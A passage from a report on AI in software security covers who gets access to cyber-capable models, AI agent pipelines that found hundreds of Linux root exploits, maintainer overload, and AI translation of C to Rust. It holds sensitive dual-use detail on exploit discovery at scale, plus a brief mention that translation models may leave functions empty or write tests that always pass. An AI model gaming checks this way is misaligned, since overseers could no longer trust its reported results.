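The tighter rules follow from OpenAI's safety argument. OpenAI had justified broad access to GPT-5.6 partly because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and it warned that this advantage might shrink. That argument is harder to sustain for a model that can write hundreds of Linux exploits. IAPS had also recommended stricter rules for more dangerous models.

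### Who should decide who gets access?

Supporters of broad access want AI to reach the hospitals, small companies and independent researchers that a short list of partners leaves out. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, it told Nextgov/FCW that giving many defenders trusted access was better than tightly restricting access to a few, because defenders could then move faster than attackers could adapt (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*).

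The objection to a large program is that it is harder to police. Each additional account is another that a criminal could steal, rent or obtain under false pretenses. A small program can also be breached, as when a group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, but the developer has fewer people to watch. A breach is also more dangerous when the model can carry out most of an attack by itself.

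A drawback of narrow access is that it gives a few companies power over which security firms can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access also helps the AI companies make money from their most powerful models.

Four Comcast employees, writing for the policy group Aspen Digital, argue that individual companies should not make these choices alone. No developer knows all the equipment that power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on, so private selection will leave some of it unprotected. They propose public rules that answer five questions:

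- Who is eligible? They favor organizations whose failure would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those especially likely to find important flaws.
- What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
- In what order do organizations get access, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads?
- Who brings the companies and government agencies together?
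- Who sets the rules on misuse, and what happens to those who break them?

Their proposal is modeled on coordinated disclosure. Researchers and software makers once fought over whether to publish flaws, until emergency response teams and standards bodies developed common rules. Comcast has an interest in the proposal because, as a large network operator, it would probably pass the proposed test. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and rejected applicants would at least know which standard they had failed to meet.

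OpenAI's program already meets part of this standard. OpenAI publishes the tiers, the permitted uses and the main security requirements. It also lists broad eligibility factors, such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It doesn't publish how it weighs these factors, and it still makes the decision itself. More detailed criteria would make the process fairer, but they could also help impostors fake their eligibility.

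### Tools that find and fix flaws

Many organizations would rather have a product that finds and fixes flaws than a less restricted chatbot. OpenAI's Codex Security works out how someone might attack a program, looks for flaws along those routes, tests them in an isolated environment and suggests patches for a person to review. Selected maintainers of important open-source projects can use it with free credits. By April 2026, Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

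By late June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to TestingCatalog. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check counted more than 500,000 others as fixed. The reviewers' count is better evidence because a person confirmed each fix. Neither count measures how many of the flaws attackers could have exploited.

Anthropic's Claude Security also scans a customer's code and proposes patches. The company reported that users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. Companies were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for an outside maintainer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use its public models for legitimate work that the safeguards would otherwise block. In June, Anthropic was preparing a formal process for deciding who could use the less restricted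 Mythos 5.

Google uses Big Sleep to find software flaws and CodeMender to write and test repairs. In 2024, Big Sleep found a memory-safety flaw in the widely used SQLite database before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025, Google said Big Sleep had helped it find another SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, its researchers had used it to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. They reviewed every patch before submitting it.

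Google at first ran both tools itself, so outsiders benefited through the repaired software. By November 2026, it was also giving vetted defenders its advanced Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards through its Fairwind program. The leading American developers had therefore all adopted some form of selective access.

### Turning access into protection

OpenAI has paid for defensive work since 2023 through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. In February 2026 it committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients were the specialist companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

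In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion, a hundred times as much, to water and electricity providers, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* explains that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, together with training and technical support. Recipients can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old firewall. Applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

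OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months. If most of it is spent on running models, organizations with few security staff would together have to use about $5.5 million worth of AI a day. They would also need people to check the findings and install the fixes.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) had raised this problem three months earlier in *Beyond Glasswing*, published in Lawfare. A hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it into old systems without interrupting care. Security companies have little reason to build products for small customers with unusual equipment, and training new specialists takes years. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools designed for particular sectors, test them on replicas of real control systems, and send engineers to work alongside the people who will use the tools. They cite a US health research program spending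 more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

OpenAI can also reach small organizations through its partner program. Users with ordinary Daybreak access may not extend it to their customers, but since June approved security vendors have been able to build OpenAI's models into products or use them in services that their own experts run. More than 35 such products and services were available by September. Check Point, for example, uses the models to research newly disclosed flaws and create protections against them, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. A small hospital that can afford such a vendor can benefit without passing OpenAI's checks itself.

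OpenAI has also tried direct support. After attacks on US water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. Teams used the support to check their code and settings and to develop patches while the water systems kept running, although OpenAI didn't say how many flaws they fixed. The September plan adds a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of public bodies defend their networks. The pilot offers only an initial group of those bodies model access, training and hands-on help.

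## AI repair of open-source code: from DARPA's contest to the Linux kernel

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change, usually for free. Most commercial products contain some. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that the most widely used open-source code would cost about $4 billion to write once, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own version.

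Little of that value comes back as money for upkeep, and a project that millions of machines rely on may have only a few people working on it. A Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects found that in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 percent of the code added in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The same few developers have to answer security reports, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, describes researchers using the code-hosting site's private reporting channel at record scale. Górny (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, explains in *The next circle of security hell* that even when a report is correct, a maintainer who has triaged it still has to write a fix or check that the one supplied works and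 breaks nothing else. Rejecting a report also takes time, because the maintainer has to explain why. AI adds to this work if it only finds flaws, but it could take over much of the work if it repairs code well.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the first large test of whether software could find and fix security flaws without human help. Its AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023 and ended with a final in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that combined language models with older methods of automated testing. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, and the systems had to find and repair the flaws on a fixed budget.

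The scoring favored repair. A system could earn two points for an input that triggered a flaw and six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Slower submissions earned fewer points, and a high share of wrong ones lowered the team's score. This gave teams a reason to withhold doubtful reports, which waste maintainers' time.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, or 61 percent of all those planted. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. The planted flaws were easy to score because the organizers knew the answers, but the 18 real ones are better evidence that such systems could help a working project.

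The teams released their systems as open source, but researchers from the winning team, Team Atlanta, reported in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that all seven were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had set up for the competition and that no longer existed. The researchers moved their own system to a framework that others can run locally, and it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Trail of Bits, the security company that placed second, went on to repair open-source code for OpenAI.

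### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, controls what each program on a machine may do. In October 2026, 14 months after DARPA's final, OpenAI used the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber to search the kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the work passed through several groups of AI agents. Scout agents chose the code most worth examining. Analyst agents read it and wrote up suspected flaws, and triage agents tried to reproduce each one on an isolated virtual machine. Other agents tested whether an attacker could exploit the flaw and drafted a patch. People reviewed the results before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. The scouts narrowed the search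 to 2.8 million lines, about 7 percent of the kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

The analysts flagged 2,308 possible flaws, of which the system reproduced 1,724. It wrote 1,169 working exploits, but some used variants of the same flaw. After grouping them, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws, each with a draft patch, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

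The run cost $1.21 million at OpenAI's prices for model use, or $1,279 for each exploitable flaw. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by almost 60 percent in three months, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. An attacker with an equivalent model would have the same reduction in cost. According to OpenNET, hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

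The flaws are serious, but an attacker can exploit them only with an account or a program already running on the machine. OpenAI tested its exploits on a standard version of Linux with the usual protections switched on. Only 21 of them also worked in the hardened setup that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest. That setup exposes much less of the kernel to ordinary users, so administrators who can restrict their systems in a similar way may block most of these attacks before a patch arrives. Still, 21 is a lot by human standards, since contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026.

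### How many fixes has Linux accepted?

When OpenAI published its results on November 4, the kernel included fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, or 6 percent. Another 43 fixes were in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more flaws. Not all of these are due to OpenAI's work, because kernel developers had found some of the same flaws on their own. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the maintainers as moving quickly, which seems fair given that the run and its analysis had taken ten days.

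The count of 61 is a month old. The kernel's maintainers have merged many more AI-assisted fixes since, without sorting them by which company found the flaw. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, said that such fixes had driven most of the progress in a new test version. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that Torvalds also thought the number of these patches might have peaked.

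Other kernel maintainers, however, call themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down over the time lost to poor AI-written patches. A bad patch can take more time to handle than a bad report, because someone has to read the code closely to see what is wrong with it.

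However, the number of CVEs exaggerates the danger, because the kernel project assigns one to almost any bug that might affect security. Sultan (2026) checked 481 of them for severity and exposure in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*. None needed an emergency patch on ordinary systems, although a few were urgent for particular setups. OpenAI's 948 flaws deserve more attention than a typical CVE because each came with a working exploit.

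### New rules for AI-found flaws

The kernel project has now largely given up on coordinated disclosure for flaws found with AI. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), the reasoning is that several researchers tend to find the same such bug within a day, so an attacker has probably found it too, and secrecy mainly delays the repair.

Under the project's rules, the finder treats such a bug as public from the start and posts the fix on an open mailing list. The finder leaves out of the description how to exploit the flaw and sends the code that triggers it privately to the maintainers. Posting a fix openly also gets it tested better, because several parts of the kernel run automatic tests on posted patches and hold them back until they pass. A fix sent privately skips those checks at first.

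The rules also shift work back to the person who found the bug. New reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. If they don't answer questions within seven days, the maintainers will probably drop the report. In one case, the project dealt with bugs found by AI by deleting the driver that contained them.

Publishing a fix before users can install it can alert attackers to the flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports attempts to exploit a flaw in a web library minutes after he publicly proposed a fix. The flaw let visitors request files outside the permitted folder, which automated scanners routinely try to do, so the timing could partly be coincidence. More convincingly, he reports that his own AI agents could find the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, so an attacker wouldn't have needed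 the patch.

If a rumor is enough, keeping the patch secret protects users very little, so the kernel's policy makes sense for flaws that other people's models will soon find. It makes less sense for a flaw that only the strongest restricted model can find, because publishing the fix could give away most of the defenders' head start.

### Anthropic's dashboard

OpenAI's run was one search of one program. Anthropic has scanned open-source code across hundreds of projects with Mythos Preview and its other models, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. The figures for November 2, 2026 look like a funnel:

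| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models suspected, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and ones that maintainers may decline to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Findings that reached maintainers through the outside firms |
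| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent without that review, possibly with false alarms |
| All reports | 5,087 | The two kinds of report together, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws that maintainers fixed after receiving a report |

The rows don't form a single sequence, because findings reach maintainers by two routes. Six outside firms check some findings, and 94 percent of those they check are real. Others go directly to maintainers. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers came through the firms, so the firms have not passed on more than 4,000 of the 6,009 bugs they confirmed. Some of these are duplicates or already known, and Anthropic blames a lack of capacity for many of the others.

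The last two rows aren't successive stages either, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without answering the report, and Anthropic then counts it as patched but not acknowledged.

Of the 5,087 reports, 629 (12 percent) led to a patch, which is the fairest simple measure of progress. This share counts false alarms as unfinished repairs and includes reports that maintainers had received only days before. The success rate for real flaws that maintainers have had time to fix must be higher, but the dashboard doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

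The trend is more worrying than the percentage. By late May, Anthropic had found 23,019 candidate flaws and sent 1,596 reports. By November it had added about 14,900 candidates and 3,500 reports, or more than four new candidates for every new report. The number of patched flaws rose from 421 in late August to 629 on November 2, about three a day. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take four years. Many of them will never need a patch, and maintainers may speed up. Still, the models are finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them.

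### VulnCheck's criticism and curl's experience

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck also compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, where the company lists each finding in coded form and reveals the details later. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. The ledger also listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten reviewed findings were real.

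He also found inflated severity ratings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Another 18 flaws already had a patch before Anthropic reported them. That number could grow, because other researchers keep finding the same bugs while Anthropic's findings wait for review.

In an earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complained that nobody could tell when Anthropic would publish details. The company's policy set a normal limit of 90 days, a 45-day wait after a patch, possible 14-day extensions, and broader exceptions. By June 9, ten findings were still secret after more than 90 days.

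Anthropic's explanation accounts for part of this. The ledger identifies a flaw only once its disclosure window has closed, so it will always lag behind the dashboard. Counting public advisories also understates the number of repairs, because some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory. Anthropic warns that its count of confirmed bugs is only a rough guide and that the number of patches is more reliable, though slow to rise.

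Disclosure windows can't explain the duplicate reports, though. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports described bugs it had already reported, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic removed the duplicates from the count, but the maintainers had still received them.

The curl project shows that outside "confirmation" of a flaw can be unreliable. curl is a small program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and many other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after AI-generated junk swamped the project's small security team. Mythos Preview later produced five findings in curl. The curl team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a security flaw.

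Five findings in curl, an unusually well-checked program, can't overturn a 94 percent confirmation rate across thousands of findings. But the two numbers measure different things. An outside firm checks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer also has to decide whether an attacker could reach it, whether someone has already reported it, and whether the project ever promised that the program would be safe in that situation. Outsiders are badly placed to answer the last question, so the judgment of curl's maintainers matters more than the small number of findings suggests.

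### What should the money buy?

AI companies have mostly offered open-source projects credits for using their models. Project Glasswing's credits were worth up to 25 times its donations, and OpenAI's Daybreak fund also consists mainly of credits.

Credits mostly pay for finding flaws, which is no longer the expensive part. At the price of OpenAI's Linux run, Anthropic's $100 million in credits would pay for finding about 78,000 exploitable flaws and drafting patches for them, more than any group of maintainers could review. A free scan can help a volunteer who already has 50 unread reports, but it also adds to the backlog. Credits are more useful when projects spend them on sorting duplicates, writing tests and checking patches, though a project with enough staff may want to run its own searches.

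The next option is paid triage, in which someone other than the maintainer weeds out the bad reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 17 each, which a small team can manage. Anthropic pays for similar checks, but its outside firms have reviewed only 17 percent of its candidates.

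Anthropic also lets maintainers opt in to receiving findings that nobody has reviewed, and had sent 1,129 of these by May. This saves effort and makes sense for a project with its own people and tools, because the maintainers see flaws earlier and can judge them better than an outsider could. But it makes sense only if the maintainers consent. Anthropic's current description of direct reports also covers findings that maintainers did not specifically request, and sending those just shifts the work of triage from a wealthy company to a volunteer.

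After triage, someone still has to write the fix. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched with Trail of Bits in June 2026, pays engineers to check each finding before it reaches the maintainer and then help write the patch and its tests (The Hacker News, 2026). More than 30 projects agreed to join, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. OpenAI has also used the program to work through the less urgent flaws from its Linux run.

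Trail of Bits assigned engineers full time to 19 projects. OpenAI reported hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches from the early work. Many fixes were still going through private disclosure, so the issues without merged patches had not necessarily failed to get fixes. The gap still suggests that repair takes longer than discovery, even when skilled people are paid to do it.

Some of the most valuable work improved how projects release and test software, rather than fixing individual flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) highlights changes to the system that publishes new versions of Python, including automatic security scans and limits on what a bulk deletion can affect. The engineers also left behind testing tools that projects can keep using. Good tests can catch a mistake if someone reintroduces it after it has been patched.

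Outside engineers can prepare a patch, but a maintainer still has to approve it. If a kernel developer needed four hours to check each of OpenAI's 948 draft patches, the review would take 3,792 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. At $150 an hour, it would cost roughly $570,000, less than half of what the models cost. The review time and hourly rate are made up but plausible, and at those figures review is affordable. Finding enough people who know the code well enough to be trusted with it is harder.

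Alpha-Omega tries to pay for such people. Microsoft and Google founded it in 2022 with the Open Source Security Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation. It gives grants to important projects and the organizations behind them, including one that paid for a full-time security developer at the Python Software Foundation. Someone in that position can judge severity, reject bad reports and improve the project's defenses over several years. Part of Anthropic's $4 million donation went to Alpha-Omega and its parent foundation, and a group of AI and cloud companies gave the two a total of $12.5 million in March 2026.

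These grants are small compared with the credits. When the companies announced the March money, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. A newly hired engineer may need months to earn a project's trust, and most of the thousands of smaller projects will never get a new engineer.

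In the f × p × d formula, credits raise discovery (f), while maintainers' time and tested patches raise repair (p). Only 12 percent of Anthropic's reports have been patched so far, so p has much more room to grow. The next dollar is therefore probably best spent on a maintainer's hours or on an engineer who delivers a patch with its tests. Companies could also report flaws only as fast as each project can fix them, starting with the most dangerous. But they would then be holding back known flaws while attackers search for the same ones, so slower reporting is safe only if the money for repairs arrives quickly.

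## Memory-safe languages: Android's move to Rust and proposals for mandates

Memory-safe languages keep one large class of flaws out of new code, whereas triage, patches and paid reviewers deal with flaws that already exist. Nobody has to repair the prevented flaws later, and no attacker can find them with a better AI model. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) attributes roughly 70 percent of the reported vulnerabilities in critical C and C++ programs, such as Chrome and Windows, to memory-safety flaws. Dan Wallach runs DARPA's research on replacing C with Rust, a memory-safe language that is about as fast.

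### Two mistakes that C allows

The following lines, adapted from an example of Wallach's, check a password in C:

```c
char typed[8];           // room for 8 bytes
int correct = 0;         // becomes 1 if the password is right
strcpy(typed, input);    // copies the input, however long it is
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cret!") == 0) correct = 1;
if (correct) open_account();
```

The program sets aside eight bytes but keeps copying until the input ends. If the compiler has put `correct` right after `typed` in memory, a long input spills into `correct`. C treats any nonzero value as true, so a wrong password that is long enough opens the account. This bug is called a buffer overflow. In more serious attacks, the spilled data replaces the address of the code the program will run next, and the attacker takes control of the program.

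A use-after-free is a mistake of timing:

```c
char *note = malloc(100);   // ask for 100 bytes of memory
free(note);                 // give them back
show(note);                 // use them anyway
```

After the second line, another part of the program may receive the same 100 bytes and fill them with data from an attacker. The third line then treats that data as the note.

Rust prevents the overflow by tracking the length of each array and stopping the program if it tries to write past the end. It catches the use-after-free earlier, when the program is compiled. Each piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other code may borrow the data for a while, but the compiler won't build a program that could use the data after it is freed.

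Stopping a program can also do damage, though most victims would prefer a crash to an intrusion. Wallach blames a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 on a Rust program that halted when a value it expected was missing.

Some code can't follow these rules because it controls hardware or exchanges data with older C code. Rust lets programmers mark such code as "unsafe", and mistakes in it can cause the same flaws as in C. Vander Stoep, a Google security engineer, reports in *Rust in Android* (2025) that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside these blocks, and reviewers know where to look for mistakes.

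In 2025, Google nearly shipped a buffer overflow caused by unsafe Rust code in a component that reads images, but fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have blocked an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that crash the program if anything writes to them.

### Android's record

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2022, about 21 percent of new low-level code was in Rust, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), and memory-safety flaws had dropped to 35 percent of vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reported a share of 24 percent for 2024, and Vander Stoep reported that it fell below 20 percent in 2025.

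The number of memory-safety flaws in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't fall just because other kinds of flaws became more common. The count rose slightly in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports, but the share kept falling.

The density of flaws differs even more. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, and the image-reading flaw is the only memory-safety flaw that Google has found in them. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's C and C++ code. A ratio based on one flaw is very rough, and people have had longer to search the C and C++. But at the C and C++ rate, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 flaws, and the 200,000 or so unsafe lines alone would contain about 200.

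Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's developers down. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent 25 percent less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison is fairer because it covers Google's own Android programmers, many of whom use both languages. But it wasn't an experiment, and teams may have chosen Rust for new components that were easier to work on than old C++ ones.

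### Why it helps to change only the new code

Google left most of its old C and C++ in place, and the number of flaws fell anyway. Its explanation is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the older ones over time. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share still present after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation of a codebase like Android's uses an average vulnerability lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, it has 3.4 times as many.

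Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws a year to a program, and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. The program will contain about 250 flaws at any time. If the programmers switch to Rust for new code and add no more flaws, about 92 will remain after 2.5 years and 34 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code in Rust.

Android's count fell by roughly 80 percent or more in five years, close to what the formula predicts for a complete switch. But Android kept adding C++ during that time, so Rust probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Google was also making its existing C and C++ safer, and suggests that this is why the results were better than its simulation predicted.

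### Does AI search of old code weaken the argument?

Google's formula uses the lifetimes of flaws that have been found. Undiscovered flaws have no recorded lifetime, so these averages make old code look cleaner than it is. The averages also come from a period when only people and automated tests searched for flaws. The 948 exploitable flaws that OpenAI found in the Linux kernel, which experts had been examining for decades, suggest that those searches missed many, though some of the flaws may be recent.

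The case for writing new code in Rust still holds. Adding new C code is a worse idea than before, because AI will be able to search it cheaply for flaws from its first day. AI also reduces how long old flaws remain in code if maintainers search before attackers do and can keep up with the repairs.

Google's advice that organizations can mostly leave old code alone is weaker. A criminal with a good model can search an obscure image decoder that no human attacker would bother to read. That makes it more urgent to replace old code that handles data from untrusted sources. Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of programs that read files and messages, and says hand-written C and C++ parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of CVEs. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the JSON data format with Rust versions.

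### What governments have asked for

In December 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked software makers to publish roadmaps for reducing and eventually eliminating memory-safety flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK joined the request (CISA, 2023). According to Cybersecurity Dive, a later study by allied agencies found that more than half of 172 critical open-source projects were written in memory-unsafe languages.

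CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) gave manufacturers with existing products in C or C++ until the end of 2025 to publish a memory-safety roadmap, starting with the riskiest parts, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. The guidance calls it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language could be used instead.

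The same document states that it imposes no requirements. The deadline has passed, and CISA neither checks whether companies met it nor keeps a central list of roadmaps. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced a joint guide with the NSA that is also only advisory. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reports that the guide acknowledges older languages are still necessary in places.

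The United States has since moved further from mandates. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal suppliers to attest that they developed software securely, calling the process unproven and burdensome, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. The rule covered secure development in general, not memory safety in particular. The two officials who persuaded hundreds of companies to sign CISA's voluntary security pledge now run their own organization, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

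No binding US rule requires a memory-safe language or even a roadmap for adopting one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires secure design but doesn't prescribe a language.

A mandate would apply to companies that save money by leaving the risk to their customers. However, a rule that named approved languages would become outdated, and it would burden small equipment makers whose chips come with tools only for C. Requiring companies to publish roadmaps would cost much less and would at least show buyers which suppliers have no plan, though a company could ignore its roadmap unless somebody checked.

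### Translating C with AI

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Automatic converters have existed for years, but they produce long, unsafe Rust that copies the structure of the original C. General-purpose AI writes better Rust but makes unpredictable mistakes, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*.

DARPA's Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) program pays six teams to combine the two approaches. It aims to produce code of the quality that a skilled Rust programmer would write (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Work began in June 2025, and one group of four universities received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

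Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe the tool that Intel built for the program:

1. The tool splits a C program into functions, data structures and global variables, and starts with those that the others depend on.
2. A language model translates one piece. A setting makes the compiler reject any unsafe code, and the model tries again if the piece doesn't compile.
3. A thin wrapper lets the remaining C code use the new Rust piece, so the half-translated program still runs.
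4. The tool runs the available tests on this mixture and retranslates any piece that fails.
5. When everything is in Rust, the wrappers can go, though old C programs can then no longer call the code directly.

Intel tried this on 80 small programs that DARPA's evaluators had chosen to test difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translations passed all their tests. With GPT-5.4, 70 did, compared with 63 when the model received no test results while translating. Both models are now well behind the best available.

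A larger trial shows why a program that compiles may still not work. Intel gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, to translate, and withheld the tests. The translation cost around $2,500, or two cents a line. It contained no unsafe code and compiled, but several commands crashed as soon as they ran. In one place, the program compared two memory addresses instead of the values stored there. In others, the model had left functions empty, which the compiler accepted.

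The repairs took a person eight hours and $6.50 of further AI use. Afterwards the program completed its benchmark, and one of its commands gave exactly the same output as the original on a real project. The other commands could still differ from the original in cases nobody tried.

### How do you know the translation does the same thing?

Wallach considers this harder than the translation itself. Many old programs have few tests and no written specification, so the only full description of what the program should do is the C code, bugs included. If the C version crashes when a user leaves something out and the Rust version doesn't, the two aren't equivalent, but few people would want the Rust version to crash too.

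A common method is to give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. Differential fuzzing does this with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google used it when replacing giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, with a Rust version written with AI help. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but the AI still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

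AI can also write the missing tests. Intel used Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 C libraries, and they covered an average of 88 percent of the branches, the points where a program can take one path or another. The tests cost an average of $13.20 per library and guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. But the libraries were small, and covering a branch only means that some input reached it. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model may also write a test that always passes.

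### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes using AI to move 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust before 2030. A new nonprofit would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, with the US government paying $50 to $75 million and industry much of the rest. Raising that money was still a challenge when IEEE Spectrum covered the plan in *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*.

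At the price of Intel's trial, translating 100 million lines would cost only about $2.3 million. IFP expects to spend most of its budget on expert staff to check the translations and persuade projects to adopt them. That seems the right priority, because a translation protects people only if they install it.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws at $4.8 million per incident, and that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding a flaw then saves $27,000 on average, so the 100 million lines would need to contain about 74,000 memory-safety flaws for the total to reach $2 billion. That density is close to what Google reports for its C and C++ code, but many of IFP's target libraries are decades old. If they have 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws, as Google's formula suggests for code just five years old, the saving drops to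 between $270 million and $590 million.

Even the lower figure exceeds the cost, but it depends on nearly everyone adopting the new libraries and on the translations adding no serious flaws. The figure could also be too low, because a flaw in a popular library can cause many incidents and IFP's calculation seems to count only one for each exploited flaw.

### The case against rewriting

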